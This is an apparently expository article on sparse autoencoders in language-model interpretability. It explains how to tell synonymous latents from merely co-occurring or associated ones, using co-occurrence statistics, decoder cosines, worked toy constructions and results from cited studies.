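# Co-occurring and synonymous features in sparse autoencoders

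## What are features in a sparse autoencoder, and what would make two of them synonyms?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The individual numbers in this vector, or neurons, are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder represents the vector using a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active on any one token. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one thing.

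Anyone who browses these units will soon find pairs that look alike. For example, two units might both fire on sentences about coffee. Perhaps both represent coffee, or perhaps one represents coffee and the other represents morning, and both fire because people write about the two together. A researcher who wants to remove the concept of coffee from a model's computation needs to distinguish these cases, because they have to find every unit that represents coffee and leave morning intact.

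### Superposition

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest model, each feature i has a direction w_i and a value f_i, and the activation vector is the sum of all the f_i w_i. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than n features, some of their directions overlap. Projecting the activation vector onto one feature's direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature present on the same input, which is called interference.

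Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. For example, two features can share a single dimension if one raises its value and the other lowers it. Setting negative values to zero recovers the first feature, and flipping the sign before doing the same recovers the second. Errors arise only when both features are present, and the unexplained share of their variance goes to zero as they become rarer. Shi and colleagues note that a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained in this case. They also warn against inferring superposition from mixed neurons alone, since perpendicular feature directions also produce mixed neurons when they don't line up with the neurons.

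### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

Write a(x) for the activation vector at one place in the model on input x, where an input is a token together with the text before it. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes one nonnegative number for each unit j:

h_j(x) = ReLU(w_j · a(x) + c_j)

Here w_j is the unit's row of encoder weights, c_j sets its threshold, and ReLU is the function just described, which turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the units' contributions:

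â(x) = h_1(x) d_1 + … + h_m(x) d_m + b

Each d_j is a direction in the same space as a(x), scaled to length one, and b is a constant bias vector. The output â(x) should be close to the original a(x).

A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, with its encoder row and decoder direction. The latents form the dictionary, and their number, m, is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, but most of their close analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents.

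Training minimises the squared distance between a(x) and â(x), averaged over inputs, plus an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the h_j(x). Training therefore favours activating a latent only where this reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. TopK designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input. A dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active on one token.

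Without pressure toward sparsity, endlessly many combinations of latents would reconstruct the vector equally well, because the encoder has to find m numbers from a vector of n, and m is usually far larger than n. Assuming that only a few features are present at a time narrows the choice. A low L0 also keeps the result readable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that a person could not use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term were clear.

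The same pressure can also merge concepts that occur together. Suppose that coffee and morning always appeared together, at the same strength z, along two perpendicular directions. Two separate latents would reconstruct the vector with a total activation of 2z. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions would reconstruct it just as exactly with an activation of about 1.41z, and would count once towards L0 instead of twice. More generally, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always co-occur in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Real texts also mention coffee in the evening, so this is a limiting case, but it shows that a dictionary reflects the statistics of its training texts as well as the model.

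### Latents and features

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the learned unit and for whatever the unit picks out. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as the encoder-decoder component and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that a latent may capture. The question of synonyms requires this distinction because it asks whether two latents stand for the same feature.

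Zhang and Wang argue that each latent should stand for one concept and each concept should have one latent. Synonymous latents break the second requirement. Their counting argument suggests why duplicates appear. When a dictionary has more latents than the layer has concepts, the surplus latents must either stay inactive or duplicate other latents. But the number of concepts depends on how finely we divide them. Coffee might be one concept or a dozen different drinks, and nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real language model.

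### Firing, writing and effect

The construction of a latent offers two things to compare, and the rest of the model supplies another.

Activation similarity compares the firing patterns h_j and h_k over many inputs. It ranges from 0 for latents that never fire together to 1 for latents whose activations are exactly proportional. Decoder cosine compares the directions d_j and d_k, and can be computed from the trained weights alone. Causal similarity compares, across inputs, how removing each latent changes the model's scores for the next token. If F is the part of the model that turns a(x) into those scores, removing latent j changes them by F(a(x) − h_j(x) d_j) − F(a(x)).

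The first two are separate measurements, even though a latent's encoder row and decoder direction belong together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, describes how a TopK dictionary can learn the right decoder direction for a known feature while the paired encoder entry is almost never active, because another latent is usually selected instead. A matching decoder direction is therefore weak evidence of when a latent fires.

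Features that fire on the same inputs can also have different effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and that makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. Together, its inputs and effects suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Someone who looked only at the inputs would classify it as a business feature, along with any latents that fire on the same sentences but make words about prices or mergers more likely.

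The training objective described above contains no term for a direction's effect on the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues argue that this effect can serve as an independent check on the direction's interpretation after training. For them, a good decomposition should let us understand when each latent is active and consistently explain what it does downstream.

### What a label records

Most people know a latent by its label, a short phrase such as "references to coffee". The standard way to produce a label is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and ask another language model to summarise what they share. A language model judge then tries to predict from the label where the latent fires on new passages. Both steps use the latent's firing patterns but not its decoder direction or its effect on the output, so accurate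 predictions cannot show that the label describes either of those. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that such labels describe what the examples have in common, not what the latent represents.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a latent's effect on the model's output. They amplified a latent, had the model generate text, and asked a judge which of three sets of texts matched the latent's label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For latents from one layer type of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the judge chose the right set in 49.2% of cases when labels were written from activating passages, and in 56.5% when they were written from the words that the decoder direction most promotes. Labels from passages were better for predicting which inputs activate the latent, so they are fairly good evidence about inputs. However, some latents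 have no simple input pattern to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one such latent, which causes the model to produce words associated with reputation.

Labels tend to be too broad, even as descriptions of when a latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent publicly labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate it, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Broad labels also make different latents look the same. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents with labels written by people and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents across 18 layers and four kinds of model component. Latents in different layers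 write into different activation vectors, so they are not simply interchangeable, even when they share a label. A shared label is therefore only a reason to examine a pair more closely.

### Coffee, espresso and morning

Four relations are easy to run together here, and a dictionary with latents for coffee, espresso and morning is enough to separate them.

Two latents co-occur if they fire on the same inputs more often than they would if they fired independently. We can check this by counting how often they fire, separately and together. In ordinary English text, a latent for coffee will probably co-occur with a latent for morning and with one for espresso.

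Coffee and morning are associated concepts. They appear in the same texts because people often drink coffee in the morning, but neither is a kind of the other. If a researcher replaced the coffee latent's contribution to the reconstruction with the morning latent's, the reconstruction would represent something different.

Espresso is a sub-concept of coffee, so every mention of espresso is also a mention of coffee. In a trained dictionary, though, the coffee latent may not fire exactly where the espresso latent does, even though one would expect both to fire there. This is called absorption.

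Synonymous latents represent the same feature, so swapping one for the other changes neither the interpretation nor the effect. They do not have to fire together. Two synonymous latents for coffee might fire on the same mentions and represent coffee jointly, or one might fire on some mentions and the other on the rest.

Co-occurrence alone is therefore weak evidence that two features are synonyms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that raw counts of joint firing don't distinguish latents that jointly represent one concept from latents for different concepts that tend to appear together in the data.

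Researchers met the same problem earlier with word vectors, which place words in a space according to the words that appear near them in text. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes similarity, the relation between cup and mug, from association (also called relatedness), the relation between coffee and cup. Synonymy is the strongest form of similarity. WordSim-353, then the most popular test of word vectors, blurred the two relations. Its raters gave coffee and cup 6.8 out of 10, more than they gave car and train. Hill and colleagues asked 500 people to rate similarity alone, and the word-vector models of the time did markedly worse on the new ratings, chiefly because of pairs that are strongly associated but not similar. The two relations do overlap. In a large collection of word associations that people had produced from memory, association strength had a correlation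 of 0.65 with closeness in a dictionary-like taxonomy, yet more than a tenth of the pairs scored below 0.25 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that are similar but not associated are rarer. *Camel* and *dromedary* come close, since they mean nearly the same thing but seldom appear in the same sentence.

### Firing patterns against directions

Suvorikova and colleagues use two constructions to prove that activation similarity and decoder cosine do not constrain each other, even when the reconstruction is perfect. In the first, the activation vector always lies along a single direction g, with varying strength. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2, another fires when it is above 2, and both have g as their decoder direction. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the second, the vector is always an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. Two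 latents fire with identical strength on every input, and each has one of the two directions as its decoder direction, so their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1. The constructions don't show how often such pairs occur in trained dictionaries, but they do mean that a pair of latents can fall into any cell of this table.

| | High decoder cosine | Low decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
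| **High activation similarity** | The latents write nearly the same thing on the same inputs, like two copies of a coffee latent. These are the best candidates for synonyms, subject to a check of their effects. | The latents fire together and write different things, like coffee and morning. Association is the first guess; the latents may also be parts of one larger concept. |
| **Low activation similarity** | The latents write nearly the same thing on different inputs, like coffee in recipes and coffee in café reviews. One feature may be divided between them. | Neither measure gives a sign of a relation, as with coffee and tax law. A relation may still exist. |

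The dromedary example belongs in the lower left cell. A search for synonyms that started from joint firing would never find the pairs in this cell. Whether they are synonyms depends on how broadly the feature is defined. If the feature is coffee, then the recipe latent and the café latent each cover part of it and write the same thing. If the feature is coffee in recipes, the two latents stand for different features, and their common direction represents what those features share. Splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one, produces many such pairs.

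Latents in the lower right cell can still be related. Bhalla and colleagues show that a dictionary may cover one continuous concept, such as the days of the week, with latents that each respond to a different part of it. Latents for Monday and Thursday belong to one structure, but they need not fire together or point in similar directions. They are not synonyms, because swapping one for the other would change the day.

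The espresso latent could fall in more than one cell, because its direction may be close to the coffee latent's or far from it, depending on how much espresso-specific information it adds to the reconstruction. Its activation similarity with the coffee latent can be low even if it fires only when the coffee latent does, because most mentions of coffee are not about espresso.

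## How is firing together measured?

Espresso and coffee can have a low activation similarity but still get the highest possible score on other measures. *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a paper on a software package for ecologists, reports about 80 measures for this kind of data. Research on sparse autoencoders uses a small subset, most of which are calculated from the same few counts.

### From counts to scores

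Suppose we run N tokens through a model and record only whether each latent fires on each token. Latent j fires on n_j tokens, latent k fires on n_k, and both fire on n_jk. These four numbers also determine how often each latent fires alone and how often neither fires.

These counts give two conditional probabilities. P(k | j) = n_jk / n_j is the fraction of latent j's tokens on which k also fires, and P(j | k) = n_jk / n_k is the fraction of latent k's tokens on which j also fires. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) uses them to link latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small. For example, two latents in one layer, one for sheep and one for the word "Lamb", each fired on at least 99.9% of the tokens on which a latent for mentions of lamb fired in the next layer.

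Several other measures compress the two conditional probabilities into one number. The overlap coefficient takes the larger of them, which equals n_jk / min(n_j, n_k). The cosine of the binary firing patterns takes their geometric mean, n_jk / √(n_j n_k). Jaccard similarity divides the shared tokens by the tokens on which at least one of the latents fires:

J = n_jk / (n_j + n_k − n_jk)

Jaccard similarity can therefore never exceed the smaller of the two conditional probabilities. All three measures are symmetric, so they have the same value whether the espresso latent fires only where the coffee latent does or the coffee latent fires only where the espresso latent does. They also leave out the tokens on which neither latent fires, which are needed to calculate how often the two would fire together by chance.

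If two latents fired independently, we would expect them to share n_j n_k / N tokens. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared real counts with this chance count in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, and found that many pairs of latents met much less often than chance predicts, while some met more often. The phi coefficient builds the comparison into the score:

φ = (N n_jk − n_j n_k) / √(n_j (N − n_j) n_k (N − n_k))

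The phi coefficient is 0 when two latents fire together as often as expected by chance, 1 when they fire on exactly the same tokens, and negative when they fire together less often than expected by chance. For rare latents, phi stays close to 0 even if they never fire together. If two latents each fire on 1% of a million tokens but never on the same token, phi is only −0.01, although about 100 shared tokens would be expected by chance.

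Mutual information measures how much we learn about whether one latent fires by finding out whether the other does. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compute it from the four combinations of firing and silence:

I(j, k) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here a and b are each 1 for firing and 0 for not firing. Dividing the mutual information by √(H_j H_k), where H_j is the entropy of latent j (our uncertainty about whether it fires), gives normalised mutual information. This is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that fire on exactly the same tokens. It has no sign, so it is also 1 if one latent fires on exactly the tokens where the other doesn't.

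All of these measures ignore how strongly a latent fires. Activation similarity takes strength into account, and so does Pearson correlation, which subtracts each latent's average activation first:

r = (E[h_j h_k] − E[h_j] E[h_k]) / √(Var(h_j) Var(h_k))

Replacing every activation with 1 or 0 turns activation similarity into the binary cosine and Pearson correlation into phi. Activation similarity is the cosine between two features' lists of activations, but Balcells and colleagues caution against calling it "cosine similarity" because it doesn't measure the angle between decoder directions.

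### Three pairs of latents

The measures disagree most when the two latents' firing rates differ or are high. The table gives their values for three invented pairs over 1,000,000 tokens. In pair (b), j is the general latent and k is the specific one.

| | (a) Equally frequent, mostly together | (b) Specific always inside general | (c) Independent and very frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of j and of k | 10,000 and 10,000 | 100,000 and 1,000 | 500,000 and 500,000 |
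| Shared tokens | 8,000 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Chance count | 100 | 100 | 250,000 |
| P(k given j) | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| P(j given k) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Binary cosine | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Phi | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 |

Pair (a) scores high on everything, whether the two latents are duplicates or merely associated.

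In pair (b), the general latent might represent food and drink and the specific one espresso. The specific latent never fires without the general one, yet Jaccard, phi and the binary cosine are all close to zero. These scores are the highest possible for latents with these firing rates, because a latent that fires on 1,000 tokens can cover at most 1% of the tokens of a latent that fires on 100,000. Such pairs can be missed because analyses tend to discard low scores early. Balcells and colleagues, for example, set all scores below 0.1 to zero to save space. That cutoff would remove pair (b) from a list of Jaccard scores but not from a list of conditional probabilities.

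The latents in pair (c) are unrelated, but their Jaccard similarity is 33 times that of pair (b). Ecologists have had the same problem with species that share sites. According to *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets*, the standard test for Jaccard similarity assumes that every species is present at half of all sites, so it takes 0.33 as the value expected by chance. For two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, the value expected by chance is about 0.005. Someone who applied the standard test to two such latents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.2 would conclude that they fire together less often than chance predicts, when they actually do so 33 times as often.

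The same Jaccard value can reflect opposite relations. Two latents that each fire on 80% of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 when they overlap as little as possible, on 60% of all tokens. Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens reach 0.6 only if they share three quarters of their firings. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, argue that this dependence on frequency makes Jaccard and the overlap coefficient uninterpretable, and they propose an index, α, that does not vary with frequency. When they reanalysed published ecological data with α, they reached very different biological conclusions.

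For latents, the objection matters most when one latent in the pair fires very often. Clarke and colleagues found a small subset of latents that fire on a great many tokens. A latent that fires on 99% of tokens will have an overlap coefficient of about 0.99 with almost any rare latent. The overlap coefficient therefore cannot distinguish inclusion from high frequency, and Jaccard and phi cannot distinguish inclusion from a weak association. No single score in the table separates all three. The two conditional probabilities and the chance count work better together. A large gap between the probabilities suggests inclusion, and the chance count shows whether frequency alone would explain that gap. It is simplest to report n_j, n_k, n_jk and N, since readers can then compute any of the binary scores.

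Even complete inclusion is weak evidence that two latents are related in meaning. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives examples of unrelated latents that satisfy one-way inclusion. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a method for arranging latents into a graph of general "parents" and specific "children", which requires the parents to be active on a minimum share of the child's tokens. It also requires the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, partly to reject spurious links.

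### Same token or same text

So far, "firing together" has meant firing on the same token. In the sentence "I drink coffee every morning", a latent that fires only on "coffee" and one that fires only on "morning" fire in the same sentence but on different tokens. Clarke and colleagues count by token, whereas Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, count two latents as co-occurring if both fire within a block of 256 tokens.

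*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) counts co-occurrences at four levels of a biology textbook. A latent is present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold, and in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in at least one of its sentences. The paper computes Jaccard similarity separately at each level.

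Scores from different levels are not comparable, because a latent is present in a larger fraction of long units than of short ones. Two independent latents that each fire on a random 1% of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005 when counted by token. In blocks of 256 tokens, each fires at least once in about 92% of blocks, and their Jaccard similarity rises to 0.86. Phi would stay near zero in both cases. Real firings come in clumps, so the rise in Jaccard similarity would usually be smaller, but any pair would show some of it.

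The right window depends on the purpose. The decoder sums the latents' contributions separately for each token, so only same-token counts can show whether two latents contribute to the same reconstruction. Wider windows measure whether two latents belong to the same topic, which is useful for finding associated concepts but a poor guide to synonyms.

A wider window also requires choosing how to summarise a latent's activity within it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* compares the maximum activation, which shows whether a latent fires strongly anywhere in a passage, with the firing frequency, which measures how much of the passage it fires on. A coffee latent that fires once, strongly, in a long article about commuting would have a high maximum activation but a low firing frequency.

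### What counts as firing

Most researchers count a latent as firing only when its activation exceeds a threshold above zero, because many latents have weak activations that are hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues use a threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small to reduce noise, and Li and colleagues use 1 for Gemma 2 2B.

A fixed threshold treats latents unequally. Balcells and colleagues found that the largest activation a latent reaches varies widely across latents, so one latent might never exceed a given value while another nearly always does. They therefore count a latent as firing when its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum. But that maximum is a single observation. If a coffee latent reached 50 on one odd token and otherwise stayed below 9, none of its ordinary activations would count as firing.

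Whether two latents appear to co-occur can depend on the threshold. Suppose a coffee latent fires strongly on coffee and faintly on tea. It co-occurs with the tea latent on almost every mention of tea if the threshold is zero, but may never do so if the threshold is 20%. Both counts are correct, but only the lower threshold would reveal that the coffee latent contributes slightly to the reconstruction of tea.

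Measures that use activation strength avoid the threshold, but they let the strongest activations dominate. If both latents in pair (a) fire with strength 1 on their 8,000 shared tokens and with strength 10 on the 2,000 tokens where each fires alone, their activation similarity is 0.04. If we swap the strengths, it is above 0.99. The binary cosine is 0.80 in both cases. A large gap between the binary and weighted scores is worth investigating because it means that the latents behave differently on strong activations than on weak ones.

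Some methods mix the two approaches. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses the probability that one latent is active given that a second is active, but weights each sample by how strongly the second fires.

### Which tokens, and how many

Language models usually receive a marker at the start of every input, and latents that fire on this marker co-occur there, whatever else they represent. For example, if two latents fire on all 1,000 markers in a million tokens, and each also fires on 100 other tokens where the other does not, their Jaccard similarity is 0.83. Without the markers, it is 0. Clarke and colleagues found that the opening marker produced strong co-occurrence in Gemma 2 2B, so they ignored all special tokens, including padding and end markers. The problem did not arise in GPT-2 Small because the autoencoders' training data did not include the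 opening marker.

The choice of texts can change how strongly two latents appear to be associated. Suppose a tenth of a million-token corpus consists of lifestyle articles. Within those articles, a coffee latent and a morning latent each fire on 10% of tokens, independently of each other, and neither fires anywhere else. Each fires on 10,000 tokens, and they share 1,000. That overlap is ten times the chance count over the whole corpus (phi = 0.09) but equal to the chance count within the lifestyle articles (phi = 0). The latents are associated only because both fire in the same kind of article. Jaccard similarity is 0.05 in both cases because it excludes tokens on which neither latent fires. It therefore stays the same when irrelevant text is added, but it can't be used to detect the effect of the shared topic.

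It therefore makes sense to compute the same score on several kinds of text. Suvorikova and colleagues define activation similarity relative to a distribution of inputs, and recompute it for each context while keeping the trained dictionaries fixed. They also average over the tokens of each document before averaging over documents, so a short document counts as much as a long one. Winnicki and colleagues instead use history and geology textbooks as a contrast to remove latents that aren't specific to biology, since latents for punctuation and formatting would otherwise crowd the results.

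Finally, measuring how often rare latents fire together takes a lot of text. Clarke and colleagues report that the number of latents active per token in GPT-2 Small levels off at about 30 as dictionaries get wider. Their widest dictionary has 49,152 latents, so the average latent fires on roughly one token in 1,600. Two independent latents with that firing rate would both fire on about four tokens in 10 million by chance. We would learn very little about their relation from seeing one shared token, or seven.

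Balcells and colleagues found that, between two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small, at least 96% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer tokens in a sample of 2 million, and 86% were in a sample of 10 million. They warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten shared tokens may be spurious. Extending the sample to 100 million tokens changed the Pearson correlations by only 0.00019 on average, which they took as a sign that 10 million was enough. But most pairs have correlations near zero in any sample, so this average could hide large changes in the few pairs that matter. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* drops every latent that is active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. This removes unreliable conditional probabilities, but it also removes the rarest and most specific latents from the search.

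## Why can two features fire together and point in different directions?

The measures in the last section describe when latents fire, not what they add to the reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues proved with two constructions that the first does not determine the second, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Working through these constructions helps explain which kinds of pairs training is likely to produce.

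### Two ways to divide a vector

In the first construction, every activation vector has the form a = z(g_1 + g_2), where g_1 (coffee) and g_2 (morning) are perpendicular directions of length one and only the strength z varies. One latent writes g_1 and the other writes g_2, so their decoder cosine is 0. Both fire with strength z, so their activation similarity is

E[z²] / √(E[z²] E[z²]) = 1

In the second, a = zg and both latents write g, so their decoder cosine is 1. One fires with strength z when z is at most 2, and the other fires with strength z when z is above 2. Their activation similarity is 0 because h_j h_k is 0 on every input. Any other rule that assigns each input to exactly one latent would also work, as long as both sometimes fire.

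The two constructions have something in common, which we can see from the average squared length of what two latents write together:

E‖h_j d_j + h_k d_k‖² = E[h_j²] + E[h_k²] + 2 E[h_j h_k] (d_j · d_k)

The last term measures how much the two contributions overlap. One of its factors depends on joint firing and another on the directions, so the term is zero if either factor is zero. The coffee and morning latents split the vector by direction and the other two split it by input, so neither pair duplicates contributions. If two latents with the same direction g instead each fired with strength z/2 on every input, the last term would be half of the total.

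### The price of separate latents

Sparsity works against the first construction. As the coffee and morning example showed, a single merged latent along (g_1 + g_2)/√2 needs an activation of 1.41z, instead of a total of 2z across two latents, and lowers L0 by one. In a TopK dictionary, merging frees one of the k places for another latent.

Merging two latents that always fire together reduces total activation most when their directions are very different. If the cosine between the directions is c, the merged latent needs an activation of z√(2 + 2c), compared with a total of 2z for the separate latents. The merged activation is 1.73z for a cosine of 0.5 and close to 2z for nearly parallel directions.

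Separate latents for coffee and morning are only worth having if the two concepts sometimes occur apart. The table compares three dictionaries, assuming that each concept has strength 1 whenever it is present.

| Dictionary | Both concepts present | Only one present |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for coffee and morning | Exact; total activation 2; two latents active | Exact; total activation 1; one latent active |
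| One merged latent | Exact; total activation 1.41; one latent active | Misses half of the squared length; activation 0.71; one latent active |
| Separate latents and a merged one | Exact; total activation 1.41; one latent active | Exact; total activation 1; one latent active |

Suppose the training loss is the squared error plus 0.1 for each unit of activation. Compared with separate latents, a single merged latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 on every input with both concepts and raises it by about 0.47 on every input with only one. Merging therefore reduces the average loss only if fewer than about one in nine of the inputs that contain either concept contain just one. Merging also frees a latent for something else, which matters more in a narrow dictionary.

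The dictionary in the last row does at least as well as the others everywhere, but it needs an extra latent. Dorrell (2026) argues more generally in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a third latent aligned with the input's vector could reconstruct it equally well with less activation. If there were no limit on the number of latents, this would continue until every input had its own. In practice, we might expect a wide dictionary to contain a latent for morning coffee alongside separate latents for morning and coffee. The separate latents would then fire only when their concepts occurred apart, so their activation similarity could be close to zero even though the concepts are strongly associated.

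Dorrell also derives a condition that a dictionary must meet to be at a local minimum of its loss. Take two latents j and k that are each silent on some inputs, and let c be the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Among the inputs where j is silent, the largest value of h_k must be at least 1 − c times its average over all inputs, and the smallest must be at most that amount. The same must hold with j and k exchanged. The latents in the first construction fail this condition because k is silent whenever j is. They could meet it only if c were 1, which would make them copies of one latent.

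Perpendicular latents meet the condition easily. It is enough for the morning latent to reach its average activation on one input without the coffee feature, and for the coffee latent to reach its average on one input without the morning feature. A sparse latent's average is low because it includes all the inputs on which the latent is inactive. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so a pair that meets it may still have a higher loss than a merged latent.

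Dorrell tested the condition on 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 Small dictionary, or about 14 million pairs, and found no violations on the web text used for training. Violations appeared on code and on French and German Wikipedia, mostly in pairs where one latent fired only when the other did, which is the situation that leads to absorption. Activation similarity computed on other kinds of text can therefore reflect a relation that was absent from the dictionary's training data.

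*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports merging in a setting where the true features were known. Each input combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, as a picture might combine a shape with a colour. All four combinations were equally likely. The sparse autoencoders mostly learned the combinations, and when the two features in each input were equally strong, only one of five training runs found any true feature.

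In this experiment, a given shape and a given colour occurred together no more often than chance predicts. Features can therefore merge without being correlated if they are often present together and the dictionary has room for their combinations. Two shapes and two colours give four features and four combinations. Ten of each would give twenty features but a hundred combinations, and Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features as the sets grow.

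Penalizing the cosines between decoder directions also did not help. The combinations were at the same angles to one another as the true features, so the cosines did not show that any features had merged.

When inputs contained only one feature 75% of the time, more runs found the true features, but not reliably. The activation penalty alone does not seem to explain the failures. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the penalty favors the true features on such data, because their latents need an average total activation of about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for latents that represent the combinations. Some runs may have settled on the worse solution.

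### Features that never come apart

If coffee and morning always occur together at the same strength, every activation vector lies on the line through g_1 + g_2. Many other pairs of directions have the same sum, and all of them reconstruct the data equally well. To separate the concepts, we would need other evidence, such as the effect of removing g_1 alone from the model's computation.

A reader commenting on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* raises a similar objection to its use of the term "true features". The reader argues that the plane spanned by two features has infinitely many perpendicular bases, and that the autoencoder's training data contain no information about which one the experimenters chose. The objection is strongest when the features always occur in combination, because inputs that contain a single feature lie along its direction and so provide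 some of the missing information.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. One of their assumptions, needed to separate latents, is that for every latent there are pairs of inputs on which it is the only active latent in common. If the coffee latent never fires without the morning latent, any two inputs that share coffee also share morning, and the assumption fails. Such pairs only need a probability above zero. But a real training run has limited data, so concepts that occur separately once in a million tokens may be nearly as hard to separate as concepts that always occur together.

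Their analysis also requires latents that fire together to have sufficiently different directions. Suppose two active latents have a decoder cosine of 0.95. Moving one unit of activation from one to the other changes the reconstruction by a vector of length 0.32, compared with 1.41 if the latents were perpendicular. Ordinary reconstruction error can easily hide the smaller change, which makes it hard to determine from the data how much each latent should fire. Perpendicular directions make this much easier, provided that one concept sometimes appears without the other.

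Even a fixed set of decoder directions may not determine which latents fire. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The similarity between two latents' activations can therefore change while the cosine similarity between their decoder directions stays the same.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews a classical condition for a vector's sparse representation to be unique. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different exact representations that each use at most m latents. A dictionary with latents for coffee, morning and their combination has a spark of at most 3, because the combination's direction is a sum of multiples of the other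 two. The guarantee then covers only vectors that need one latent. For example, g_1 + g_2 has two representations, one that uses the coffee and morning latents and one that uses only the combination latent. If two latents have the same direction, the spark falls to 2 and there is no guarantee even for m = 1.

### Why synonyms seldom fire together

Joint firing is wasteful for synonyms, more clearly so under TopK than under an L1 penalty. Suppose two latents in a dictionary both write g, the direction for coffee. If both fire with strength z/2, they reconstruct zg exactly as one latent with strength z would. Their total activation is still z, so an L1 penalty alone doesn't discourage this. But L0 rises from one to two, and in a TopK dictionary the second copy takes a place that could have gone to a latent with a different direction. If the copies are not exactly parallel, the L1 penalty rises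 too, though only slightly. Two latents 20 degrees apart, with g halfway between them, need a total activation of 1.015z.

The second construction avoids this waste by dividing the inputs between the latents. Only one latent fires at a time, with the same activation a single coffee latent would have, so two synonyms in one dictionary may have an activation similarity near zero.

However, the division has no advantage over a single latent either. Dorrell analyses vectors that vary along one direction and finds that an optimal dictionary needs only one latent if the feature is absent from more than half of the inputs. It needs no extra latent for unusually strong activations, even if these form a separate cluster. A standard encoder also could not compute the division at z = 2 exactly, because a ReLU applied to a linear function of z cannot rise with z and then drop to zero.

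A language model's activation vector represents more than coffee. Suppose another direction, perpendicular to the coffee direction g, distinguishes recipes from café reviews. One latent's encoder row can give this direction a positive weight and the other's a negative weight. With suitable thresholds, one latent fires on coffee in recipes and the other on coffee in reviews, while both still write g. If each also writes some of what is specific to its context, the cosine similarity between their decoder directions falls below 1. The split is then useful because a single latent reconstructs both coffee and its context.

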